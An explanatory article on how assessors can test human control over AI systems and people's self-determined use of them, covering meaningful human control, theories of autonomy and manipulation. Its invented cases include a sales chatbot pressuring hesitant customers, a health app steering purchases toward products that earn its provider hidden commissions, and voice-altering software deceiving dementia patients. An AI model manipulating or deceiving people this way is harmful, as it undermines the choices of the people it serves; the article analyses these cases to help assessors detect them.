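# Human control and self-determined use of AI systems: setting and testing autonomy criteria in AI assessment

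## What an assessment of autonomy is meant to protect

An AI assessment is a structured examination of an artificial intelligence system against stated requirements, such as fairness, reliability or data protection. Many assessment schemes include a section on human autonomy and control, in which the assessor checks whether people can direct, correct and stop the system, and whether those who use it do so by their own informed choice. These requirements have become urgent because software that learns its behaviour from data now ranks job applicants, suggests diagnoses and steers vehicles, and because many human decisions begin with its output.

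### Who asks for an assessment, and why

The basic reason for assessing AI systems is that buyers and users cannot check the systems themselves. *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Cremers, Englander et al., 2019) makes this argument. It is a white paper written for Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, with funding from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. AI applications rely on large amounts of data and complex models, so customers have no practical way to find out whether a product has the features its seller promises. The paper proposes that accredited, neutral inspectors certify AI applications, using a catalogue of requirements to check whether the technology is reliable and its use is legally and ethically responsible. Certification would also help buyers compare products, but its main purpose in the paper is to protect people's fundamental legal and ethical interests.

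Various parties commission assessments. A developer may want something to show customers or a guide to building the product properly. A company may want to examine another firm's system before relying on it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the assessment catalogue that grew out of the white paper, is meant for both developers and outside assessors. It predicts that assessments will become a selling point in some markets and a condition of approval in others. A bad result may therefore deprive a provider of a marketing claim or keep the product off the market.

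European law uses the narrower term "conformity assessment". *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. The provider then uses the CE marking to indicate that the system meets them.

The EU AI Act requires no outside inspection for most high-risk uses. It lists eight fields in which a system can count as high-risk because of its use, and for seven of them, including employment, *Article 43*, in the European Commission's edition, prescribes internal control. Under this procedure, set out in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation. An employer who wants a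 neutral opinion on a hiring tool therefore has to commission one. Technical standards and national frameworks for conformity assessment have also arrived late, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as one of its reasons for amending the Act in July 2026.

### The people involved

The following example, including its figures, is invented to help distinguish the roles. A software company sells a tool that screens job applications. An employer uses it to screen all 1,200 applications it receives each month, and the tool recommends rejecting 900. Two recruiters have a combined 60 hours a month to review those recommendations, or four minutes per application.

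Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

The Act's list of definitions does not cover the other people an assessment of autonomy has to consider. They need names too, because individuals can be tired or flattered in ways a company cannot. A user works with the system. An overseer is assigned to watch the system and correct it. An affected person is someone the output is about. The assessor examines the whole arrangement, and may be an outside inspector or, under internal control, an employee of the provider.

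One person can hold several of these roles. The two recruiters are both users and overseers, which is awkward because users want the tool to save them time, while overseers are supposed to spend that time questioning its results. The 1,200 applicants are affected persons. They may never see the tool, and some may not know it exists. Someone who asks a health app what to eat is both user and affected person, and probably has no overseer.

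### Two meanings of one word

"Autonomy" in an assessment heading can refer to the people or to the machine. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to set their own goals, choose the means and act on reasons they accept as their own. Cremers and colleagues define it broadly as the capability for morally relevant self-determination. From this they derive a freedom to make one's own decisions, including those about one's legal position, and to determine the goals and means of one's actions. Not everyone would accept the details, and European regulations often use the word without any agreed definition, according to *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025). But theories of autonomy all recognise the capacity for self-determination as fundamental, which gives an assessor enough to begin with.

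System autonomy is the extent to which an AI system acts without a person's confirmation or supervision. The AI Act uses "autonomy" in this sense when it defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy". The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps those words. The amending regulation of the same month uses the human sense in its recitals, which count personal autonomy among the things that people lose when someone uses AI to generate intimate images of them without their consent. Readers of the Act and its amendment can tell the two meanings apart only from context.

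The confusion matters because people usually want more of one kind of autonomy and are wary of the other. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) is about inspecting the program code of AI agents (systems that carry out a task through a series of their own actions) to rate their ability to implement decisions without human oversight. A high rating of this kind is a reason for caution, while a high rating for users' personal autonomy would be good news. A manager who reads "Autonomy: high" on a summary sheet can't tell which kind was rated.

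Poretschkin and colleagues deliberately put both meanings under one heading, "Autonomy and control", because they see a conflict between them. An application that decides and acts without confirmation saves people effort but restricts their freedom to act. That is often true, but system autonomy is a poor measure of how much freedom people have lost. A robot vacuum cleaner, which the same catalogue gives as an example of a fully autonomous application, takes away very little freedom that its owner wanted to keep. The hiring tool is at the other end of the scale, because it only recommends and a recruiter has to confirm each rejection. But with four minutes a file, the recruiters may end up confirming almost everything, and then a system with little autonomy has in effect taken over their decision. An assessor has to test whether this happens, because the level of system autonomy does not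 reveal it.

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that some philosophers prefer not to call machines autonomous because doing so blurs the distinction between autonomy and automaticity. "Autonomy" goes back to the Greek word for law, and an autonomous being gives itself a law, while "automaton" has to do with movement. The paper itself treats the boundary between the two as fluid.

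Cremers and colleagues make a related point that is more useful to an assessor. They write that so-called autonomous systems can choose the means but not the actual goal. A self-driving car, for example, chooses the lane, while the passenger chooses the destination. They consider it misleading to speak of the car's "autonomy to act", because what looks like autonomy results from goals that humans have set.

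This seems right about who set the goal, but a loosely stated goal leaves a great deal to the choice of means. If the employer in the invented case asks for "suitable candidates", and the provider has trained the tool on earlier hiring decisions, the working definition of "suitable" comes from those decisions. Nobody at the employer chose it, and perhaps nobody there could state it. In the white paper's terms, the tool has still chosen only means, but that choice settled most of what the employer cared about. Cremers and colleagues describe a version of this danger when they warn that AI applications can influence people's choice of goals as well as means, particularly when the application suggests decisions, talks to people directly or forms part of a work process. A screening tool suggests decisions and forms part of a work process.

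### The white paper's guiding question

The white paper sets a guiding question for each audit area, and the one for autonomy and control is "Is autonomous, effective usage of the AI possible?" In English, "autonomous usage" could almost mean usage by an autonomous machine, but the German version uses *selbstbestimmt*, "self-determined", which makes clear that the autonomy is the person's. The white paper does not define "effective", but a natural reading is that people must also be able to do what they set out to do, so a system that left them free but too confused to use it would not pass.

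Cremers and colleagues break the question down into requirements, several of which concern control. The division of tasks between the application and the user must be clear, users need adequate control and secure ways to intervene, and it must be possible to switch the application off completely. Other requirements concern the user's choice. Users should know the risks to their autonomy and their rights to complain, and should be able to withdraw their consent. They should also be able to choose between several ways of using the application, not just accept or refuse it. Developers and operators must state how far people might come to trust the application too much or become emotionally attached to it, and how far it might steer their decisions. Users should receive the information they need without being overwhelmed.

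Nearly all of this is about users, which is a limitation. The applicants in the hiring case have the most to lose, but they do not use the tool, so a question about self-determined *use* does not cover them. Two more general statements in the white paper do apply to them. The first is that AI may not disproportionately restrict the autonomy of individuals and social groups, and the second is that everyone involved should have the same possibilities of making a moral decision as they would have without AI.

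Comparing recruitment with and without the tool keeps the assessor's standard realistic. Without software, recruiters facing 1,200 applications would also have skimmed them, and applicants would also have received rejections with little explanation. The assessor therefore needs to examine what the tool changes. Could a recruiter impressed by an unusual career have acted on that before, and can they still? Could an applicant have reached a person who would reconsider the rejection?

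### Why control does not guarantee self-determination

Control and self-determination are separate requirements, although some schemes come close to treating them as one. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) sets out a structured argument that developers can use to justify confidence that a system is ethically acceptable. Its "human autonomy argument" must establish that use of the system does not unduly constrain the autonomy of the people at risk. The pattern divides those constraints into limits on people's rational control over the system, which includes whether the system responds appropriately to their reasons, and limits on their physical control over it. This works well for a driver, whose autonomy on the road depends on controlling the car. It works less well for a job applicant assessed by an AI system, who has no controls and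 would not normally expect any. Overseers usually hold the controls, and they may not be the people whose autonomy needs protecting.

A second invented example is a shop's sales chatbot. A supervisor sees each message before it goes out and can edit it, block it or shut the chatbot down. The chatbot tells hesitant customers, in a warm and concerned tone, that the last items are about to sell, and it applies more pressure when the supervisor asks for it. There is nothing to criticise about the human control, since the system does exactly what the responsible human wants. But the customers are still being manipulated, and better control would only make the manipulation more precise. The catalogue's list of high-risk applications includes a starker example, software that alters the voices of care staff so that patients with dementia believe they are speaking to a relative. The staff could have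 full control of this software and the patients would still be deceived.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes two ways people lose control of their own decisions. In "stealth influence", a system exerts pressure under the guise of care or expertise, and people do not defend themselves because they do not experience it as pressure. In "substitution", the system gradually takes over, through long use, functions the person used to perform. People in either position may well say they are satisfied, so asking users whether they are content may not uncover the problem, and their apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy. An assessor would have to examine how the decision came about, and in particular whether the person had real alternatives and could have disagreed.

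Use of an AI system can also be self-determined when human control is missing. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell without human intervention, and people can decide only whether to use them and how to set them up. An investor who understands this, accepts it without pressure and can take the money out next week is making self-determined use of the program, but nobody can step in to correct a bad trade as the program makes it. Because the losses may fall on other people, who agreed to nothing, an assessor cannot accept the user's informed choice as a substitute for control.

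A person can also have the final say without having control. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that users of an AI assistant do not control the action it carries out merely because they make the final choice about whether to use what it has produced. Similarly, the recruiters can refuse any of the 900 recommendations, but the tool has already sorted the applications and determined which ones reach them as presumed rejections.

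Practitioners have begun to separate oversight from autonomy. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) present a training framework for engineers and ethics reviewers, based on the European Union's list of requirements for trustworthy AI. They split the first requirement, "human agency and oversight", into "Oversight" and "Human Autonomy and Agency" so that measures could target each more precisely. They also point out that requirements can conflict, so that a measure meant to keep people safe may reduce their autonomy.

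Applying the division to the hiring tool produces different findings from the same facts. If the employer doubled the recruiters' hours, the recruiters might well correct more wrong rejections, but applicants would know no more about the tool or how to contest its output. If the employer instead explained the tool fully to every applicant and offered a review by a person to anyone who preferred it, applicants would have a real choice, but each recruiter would still have four minutes for each remaining rejection.

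## Fixing the standard for control: when human control is meaningful

A recruiter with four minutes for each rejection has some control over it. Whether that is enough depends on the standard used, and the most developed one is "meaningful human control". Roughly, people have meaningful control over a system when it responds to the right human reasons and someone can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from debates about weapons, where the people who coined it worried that a person might only confirm what a machine proposes.

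### From weapons to general use

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law. The group had noticed a contradiction in UK policy. A minister had assured Parliament that weapon systems would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as only a small technical step. According to the note, this would be legal provided that the controlling system applied the rules of war properly.

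Article 36 replied that "human control" on its own rules out almost nothing, because someone sets some parameters for even the most autonomous weapon. It asked for meaningful control over each attack. Under this standard, the operator and planners need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later said that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

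The idea quickly gained support. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, records that many states welcomed it at an expert meeting in May 2014. As the idea spread, people dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase, so UNIDIR had to ask whether the control should be over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. UNIDIR also thought that diplomats might manage without a precise definition, as they do with "unnecessary suffering" in the law of war. An assessor needs a precise definition, because a provider whose product fails will want to know which requirement it didn't meet.

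The latest round of talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules within two years, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Government experts will recommend whether those rules should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Engineers and ethicists have meanwhile begun using the phrase for civilian systems. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds that automated driving has probably seen the most applied work outside defence. The discussion in healthcare is more recent. Surgical robots mostly follow a surgeon's hand movements, so the harder questions concern software that advises on diagnosis and treatment. Liu and Xu (2025) point out in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase still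 has no universally accepted definition.

### Guidance control

The philosophers of technology Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the account that most helps an assessor in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted to prevent responsibility gaps, in which a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible because no person had enough control over what it did. An institution can always declare someone responsible, but the declaration is unfair and may not survive in court if that person lacked the knowledge, capacity or opportunity to act differently.

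In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control makes a person responsible for an ordinary action. They are compatibilists, which means they think a person can be responsible for an action even if it has causes. In their account, a person has "guidance control" over an action if the mechanism that leads to it is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own.

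A person with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help, agree that they ought to go, and be unable to leave the house. The mechanism behind their behavior does not respond to reasons. A victim of manipulation may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that someone else implanted. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin hands the decision to a device but is still responsible for the result, because they knew the coin toss was random and chose to rely on it.

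Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the two conditions of guidance control to whole systems by counting the machine as part of the mechanism. If an employer decides through a screening tool, two recruiters and a procedure, all of these together have to respond to reasons and belong to someone. They call these two conditions for a system tracking and tracing.

### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system to respond, demonstrably, to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the outcome. The word comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to distinguish knowledge from lucky belief. Let *p* be a fact that matters to the decision. A method tracks *p* if two conditional statements hold:

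- If *p* were false, the method would not report *p*.
- If *p* were true, the method would report *p*.

Both statements are about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to show that they are true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. Someone then noticed that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. The classifier would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

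A system under meaningful control has to track the relevant people's reasons as well as the facts. If those reasons changed, its behaviour would have to change accordingly.

In the invented hiring case, *p* is "this applicant can do the job". Suppose most of the employer's past hires had unbroken careers, and the tool has learned to treat a gap as a bad sign. It may still be right about most applicants, as the classifier was about most wolves. But if it rejects an applicant who spent two years caring for a parent, and would invite the same applicant if the CV showed no gap, it is tracking the gap and not the ability. Or suppose the employer decides in June to accept foreign vocational certificates. If the tool keeps rejecting people who hold them until the provider retrains it in the autumn, its output has not changed with the employer's reasons.

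Neither fault settles whether the system tracks what it should, because the recruiters are part of the system too. If they reliably put the carers and the certificate holders back into consideration, the system as a whole does.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, three things: what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects.

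The name comes from cases where responsibility traces back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to drive well by the time of the crash, but could have chosen not to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same thinking to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision avoidance system. A pilot who could have checked beforehand whether the system would allow the right action, but didn't, may be responsible for a later accident even if it was too late to act by then. If the pilot did check and the fault lay in the design, responsibility traces back to the designers. Designers therefore owe users a system they can check without undue difficulty.

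It matters that one person meets both halves of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. All of them may be acting in good faith, but a responsibility gap remains. The same could easily happen in the hiring case. The provider's engineers might know that the tool handles career gaps badly and expect the employer to look out for them, while the employer's head of personnel has formally accepted responsibility for the whole process and believes the tool has no such weakness.

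### Control without a hand on the controls

Neither condition requires a person to operate the system or approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons, however, hold that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The legal scholar Roorda has argued that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, keep control even if nobody intervenes at the moment of attack.

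Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle. A person can control an outcome from a distance, through technology, and changing the surroundings is sometimes the best way to do so. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may remain under meaningful control if it has a lane to itself. But they doubt that procedures are enough in practice, because requiring a commander to make the necessary judgements does not make the commander able to make them. The commander would have to judge, among other things, how well the weapon can follow the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether the staff could switch it off in time.

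Diplomats have also placed much of the control in limits that people set beforehand. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a draft from the UN talks that listed restrictions on time, space, type of target and number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon. States later amended the draft.

For the hiring tool, this makes the recruiter's click on each rejection much less important than it looks. The employer could drop the click and keep meaningful control, for instance by letting the tool reject only applicants who lack a licence that the job requires. (Whether the law would allow that is a separate matter.)

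### Which reasons count

Tracking does not settle whose reasons the system should respond to, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human, so they can be a designer's or a legislator's as well as the operator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow society's traffic rules even if its driver disagrees with them.

They also accept an uncomfortable consequence of their account. If a commander knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon still satisfies both conditions, because it responds to her reasons, however bad, and she is plainly responsible. The shop's sales chatbot would satisfy them in the same way. In their view, meaningful control is necessary for a system to be morally acceptable, but not sufficient.

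Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks the more basic problem is the kind of reason involved. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as a belief that it will rain together with a wish to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. Someone who wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Later work on tracking has mostly interpreted it as following people's intentions and plans, which are motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp objects that this loses the connection with guidance control. An addict acts on motivating reasons but lacks control because they cannot act on the good reasons they have to stop. So a system under meaningful control has to track normative reasons.

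In the hiring case, the tool might reproduce a manager's belief that people with career gaps are unreliable. If gaps have nothing to do with how well people do the job, the tool tracks the manager's motivating reasons but not the normative ones. An assessor who checked only that the tool did what management wanted would pass it.

But Veluwenkamp's correction creates a difficulty for some supporters of the account, who had used tracking to show who is responsible for what a car does. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. For example, the driver, the designer and the regulator all have a reason to promote careful driving, because it prevents accidents. If all reasons are like this, none belongs to the driver in particular, so the fact that a car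 tracks them cannot show who is responsible.

He sees three options. One can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting several popular moral theories. One can return to motivating reasons and give up the support of the theory of responsibility. Or one can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing alone, which he finds most plausible.

This division lets an assessor examine what the system responds to without first settling who would be to blame. Someone still has to decide which reasons are good. In the hiring case, the employer could list the job's requirements and the grounds for rejection the employer would not accept, and applicants or a works council could dispute the list.

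### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Tracing seems to invite this, because an employer that has to name a responsible human can name a recruiter, who then shields everyone else from blame.

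Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, not just someone to blame after an accident. A recruiter who has never learned how the tool treats career gaps does not meet this condition, regardless of their job description.

The answer works, but it relies on more than their formal definition contains. The definition covers only what the person understands or is in a position to understand. A lenient assessor might decide that a manual on a shelf puts someone in that position, and a person can understand a system's faults without having the authority to act on them.

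Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties to help developers apply the account. One addresses the second problem by requiring that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system. The other three are an explicit statement of the morally significant situations the system is meant to operate in, compatible representations of the task in people and machine, and explicit links between the system's actions and those of people who know they are morally responsible. A recruiter who must answer for every wrong rejection but may not slow the queue has more responsibility than authority, so the hiring arrangement would lack the property needed to meet Elish's objection.

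### Degrees of control

Calvert goes further towards a working method, with a framework that places people and organisations in layers around the technology. The user is closest, designers and trainers come next, and regulators and society are furthest out. For each layer, an analyst asks how the people and organisations in it can influence the system and how they learn from its results. In the hiring case, the analysis would include the provider's engineers and whoever trains the recruiters. An assessor who watched only the person at the screen could miss both.

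Calvert describes an earlier score for tracing in automated driving, based on how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Tracking is harder to measure because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system.

A score implies that control comes in degrees, and the original account allows for this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system responds to the relevant facts. The threshold can vary with the setting. For example, a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a shop robot. Their account includes no figures, so the assessor has to agree on a numerical threshold with the client before seeing any results.

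An assessor can assess both conditions by sampling, although nobody can check every circumstance that the two conditional statements cover. The assessor can change one fact in an application and run it again to see whether the result changes, and can ask the responsible person what the tool gets wrong.

### Requirements for an assessor

The account yields five requirements that a system and the people around it can fail:

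- **Stated reasons.** The provider and deployer have written down which facts and reasons should affect the output, which should not, and in what situations people may use the system.
- **Response to facts.** When a relevant fact changes, the final decision changes with it, and when an irrelevant one changes, it does not, in at least the agreed share of test cases. The test covers the recruiters as well as the tool.
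- **Response to new reasons.** When the deployer changes its policy, decisions follow within a stated time. The employer that accepts foreign certificates in June fails if it is still rejecting their holders in September.
- **Understanding in one person.** At least one named person can explain the system's main weaknesses without help and knows that they answer for its effects. Two people with half of this each are not enough.
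- **Power to act.** That person has the time, information and authority to correct the system's results, restrict its use or stop it.

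## Fixing the standard for self-determined use: what it takes to decide for oneself

A person's use of an AI system is self-determined if they chose it with adequate understanding and without manipulation, and can change or end it. To check for this, an assessor needs some idea of what makes a choice a person's own. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades, and which evidence an assessor should look for depends on which answer they adopt.

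An invented example makes the answers easier to compare. Ruth has used a health app for a year. It plans her meals and recommends food supplements, most of which she buys. Ruth does not know that the provider earns a commission on every sale and recommends the supplements that earn it the most. She says she is very happy with the app.

### What makes a choice one's own

The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin linked autonomy to people's attitudes to their own motives. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of that desire. On this view, people act autonomously if, on reflection, they endorse the desire that moves them. An assessor would ask Ruth whether she still wants to eat and buy as the app suggests when she stops to think about it.

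The assessor can also check whether the product allows for such second thoughts. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) point out in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that recommender systems typically learn from clicks, which reveal what people want in the moment but not what they would like to want. Someone trying to give up gaming may therefore keep getting recommendations for new games. A setting that lets users reject a whole kind of content gives them a way to correct this.

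The view's weakness is that endorsement can come too easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), the strict version of the view counts even addicts as autonomous if they don't object to their addiction, however they came to feel that way. Ruth would then count as autonomous because she is content, even if the app had taught her to be content.

Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether Ruth is responsive to reasons, a condition that also underlies the standard for meaningful control. An assessor could tell her about the commission, or show her a blood test suggesting that she doesn't need the supplements, and see whether she reconsiders. She might have a good reason to continue, but if nothing could change her mind, her contentment would be weak evidence that she is deciding for herself.

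The philosophers John Christman and Alfred Mele emphasize reasoning. In their view, autonomous people can examine their motives in the light of their other beliefs and change those motives accordingly, even if the beliefs are false. If the app wrongly told Ruth that she lacked iron, she could reason correctly from that claim and still make a useless purchase. An assessor therefore has to check both what the app told her and how she reasoned about it.

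Relational accounts also include social conditions. People need enough self-respect and self-trust to form their own point of view, and other people can take these away. In the invented hiring case, a recruiter whose manager asks for an explanation every time she disagrees with the tool may soon stop trusting her own judgement. An assessor who interviewed her alone about her reasoning would probably miss the manager's influence.

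Other philosophers, called incompatibilists, hold that people do not govern themselves at all if outside causes fully determine their motives. This may be true, but it does not help distinguish good apps from bad ones.

The assessor doesn't have to choose between the other accounts, because the task is to examine a system and its surroundings, not to certify that Ruth is autonomous. The assessor can check whether the app discourages reflection, withholds reasons that matter or undermines her confidence. Laitinen and Sahlgren provide a basis for requiring that it do none of these things. An AI system is not a moral agent, so it has no duties and cannot literally respect anyone. But it ought not to obstruct people's autonomy, in the same sense that a clock ought to show the right time, and the people who design, sell and use it have the corresponding duties.

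### The feeling of autonomy

Many questionnaires about autonomy come from psychology, particularly from Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory. Ryan and Deci hold that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness to others. Autonomy here means experiencing one's actions as willing and one's own. It does not require independence, since people can willingly follow advice, or even a rule, if they accept the reasons for it. A questionnaire might ask users how free or pressured they feel when using a product.

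The answers are useful, but people can be wrong about their own autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren set aside the mere sense of autonomy for this reason, although they think designers should promote it too. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, lists manipulation of perceived autonomy among researchers' concerns. *Infringements of AI on epistemic autonomy* describes "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent on a system.

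An assessor should therefore take a low score seriously without treating a high one as a pass. Ruth would score very well.

### Authenticity and agency

Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two dimensions of autonomy that AI can affect. Authenticity concerns whether people's beliefs, values and motives are really their own. Agency concerns whether they can make and carry out meaningful choices. Policy recommendations often disagree about the risks to autonomy, and this distinction shows that some of them address different problems.

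Ruth has a problem of authenticity, because a commission she doesn't know about shapes what she wants to buy. An applicant in the invented hiring case may know exactly what she wants and still be unable to avoid the tool, which is a problem of agency. Telling Ruth about the commission would help her a good deal, but explaining the tool to the applicant would not by itself give her another route to the job.

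Efforts to protect one dimension can damage the other. Koralus (2025) describes this dilemma in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*. Without AI support, people may be overwhelmed by complex decisions and lose agency, but with it, whoever arranges their choices may compromise their autonomy. Taking the app away from Ruth would end the hidden steering, but it might leave her unable to plan a diet she has good medical reasons to follow.

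Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, focus on autonomy within the domain where someone uses a system. A recruiter can be fully in charge of her life and still lose the ability to judge applications, or gradually adopt the tool's criteria for a good applicant. They argue that this happens partly because AI systems rarely signal when they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient hasn't held their breath during a scan and knows the image will be inaccurate. But wrong AI output usually looks like correct output, so users can't tell when they should stop relying on it and think for themselves.

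### When influence becomes manipulation

Manipulation is the most familiar threat to authenticity, but it is hard to define. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and that person is unaware of this and could not easily find out. One of the paper's examples is a psychiatrist who advertises to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst.

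The definition separates manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers people reasons they can evaluate, and from coercion, which openly restricts their options until only one makes sense. Deception is a form of manipulation, but manipulators can also tell the truth and exploit people's emotions. Susser and colleagues think even well-meant manipulation does some harm because it interferes with people's decision-making, but they accept that the benefits may occasionally justify it.

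The main objection is that some manipulation is not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) observes that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to overlook, yet people commonly call them manipulative. One response is that only the intention needs to be hidden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly treats an AI system's pursuit of an undisclosed objective, without the user's consent, as a critical feature of manipulation. An app that claims to help while it tries to sell supplements fits this description.

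Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden. On his "indifference view", influence is manipulative if it aims at a goal and the influencer did not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the other person. This covers nagging, and it gives an assessor something to look for in the provider's records. If developers selected the app's messages only by how much they increased sales, they did not select them to inform anyone. The drawback is that pleasant colours and background music could count as manipulation too, and a criterion that almost every product fails is of little use.

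Relying on intention is also difficult, because a system trained to increase sales may arrive at high-pressure tactics that nobody at the company planned. The provider can then truthfully deny intending to manipulate anyone. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest a rule for nudges, which are cues in the surroundings that steer people's choices. Someone must be able to declare the cue openly when asked, so that people can know about it and accept it. They extend this rule to cues that no person intended.

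That rule suggests a working definition. A system manipulates people if it influences their decisions by something other than honest reasons and the provider could not expect them to accept that influence if it were openly explained. Ruth would probably object to the commission if she knew about it. People who are nagged already know about the nagging and still object to it. Few would mind the background music, even if it were explained to them.

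A finding of manipulation does not automatically show that someone has lost their autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) imagine a woman who uses an app designed to free people from social expectations. The app encourages her to examine her goals, and she drops several old friends and starts training for a triathlon. She responds well to reasons and endorses her new life, but the app's influence seems excessive. Klenk and Hancock conclude that she is both manipulated and autonomous.

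The example is not decisive, because the app is open about its purpose and Susser and colleagues could deny that it manipulates her. But Klenk and Hancock are right that loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. An assessor can find manipulative design by examining the system, but has to study users to learn how it has affected them.

### Freely chosen delegation

People can decide for themselves without doing everything themselves. Someone who follows another person's advice has still judged that the advice is worth following. Laitinen and Sahlgren see no threat to autonomy in delegation that is deliberate and free of coercion and manipulation, and that leaves people more time for things they care about.

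However, it matters what people give up. Buijsman and colleagues find nothing wrong with a programmer who loses some ability to write code alone but produces better code with an AI assistant. They worry more about people who lose control over their decisions and values. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Laitinen and Sahlgren discuss, proposes considering what role the task plays in a person's life and how well they need to cope without help. Most people lose little if they can no longer do mental arithmetic, but a recruiter must be able to judge applications to be useful as an overseer.

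Delegation can have drawbacks even when everything goes well. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites research in which people who published texts ghostwritten by AI felt less ownership of them. An assessor can ask whether users knew about such drawbacks, but it is up to users to decide whether to accept them.

Users must also be able to revise a choice to delegate. *When History Overrides Intent* examines whether users of AI assistants can revise an earlier direction and keep authority over how the assistant carries it out. If Ruth asked an app for a weight-loss plan in January and has since become pregnant, her free choice in January doesn't make her use of its advice in June self-determined.

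Users may not be entitled to delegate some decisions. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that judges and doctors who outsource high-stakes decisions risk degrading their own dignity and that of the people concerned, even if the AI system always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Her argument applies to people who already have obligations because of their role or relationship, and it is strongest where life or liberty is at stake. Hiring is less extreme, but recruiters also have obligations to applicants, and a recruiter's willingness to hand over the rejections is not evidence that the applicants would agree.

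### Good arguments and helpful defaults

A system can change someone's mind without interfering with their autonomy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as having transparent goals and changing people's minds only if the evidence withstands their scrutiny. If the app shows Ruth sound evidence that she eats too much salt and she changes her diet, then on an account based on reasons, this would count in the app's favour.

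The difficult cases involve true but selective information. Ruth's app could cite only accurate studies and leave out every study in which the supplement that earns it the most money had no effect. She could check each claim and still be misled. The assessor has to check what the system left out and whether it would have mattered to the decision.

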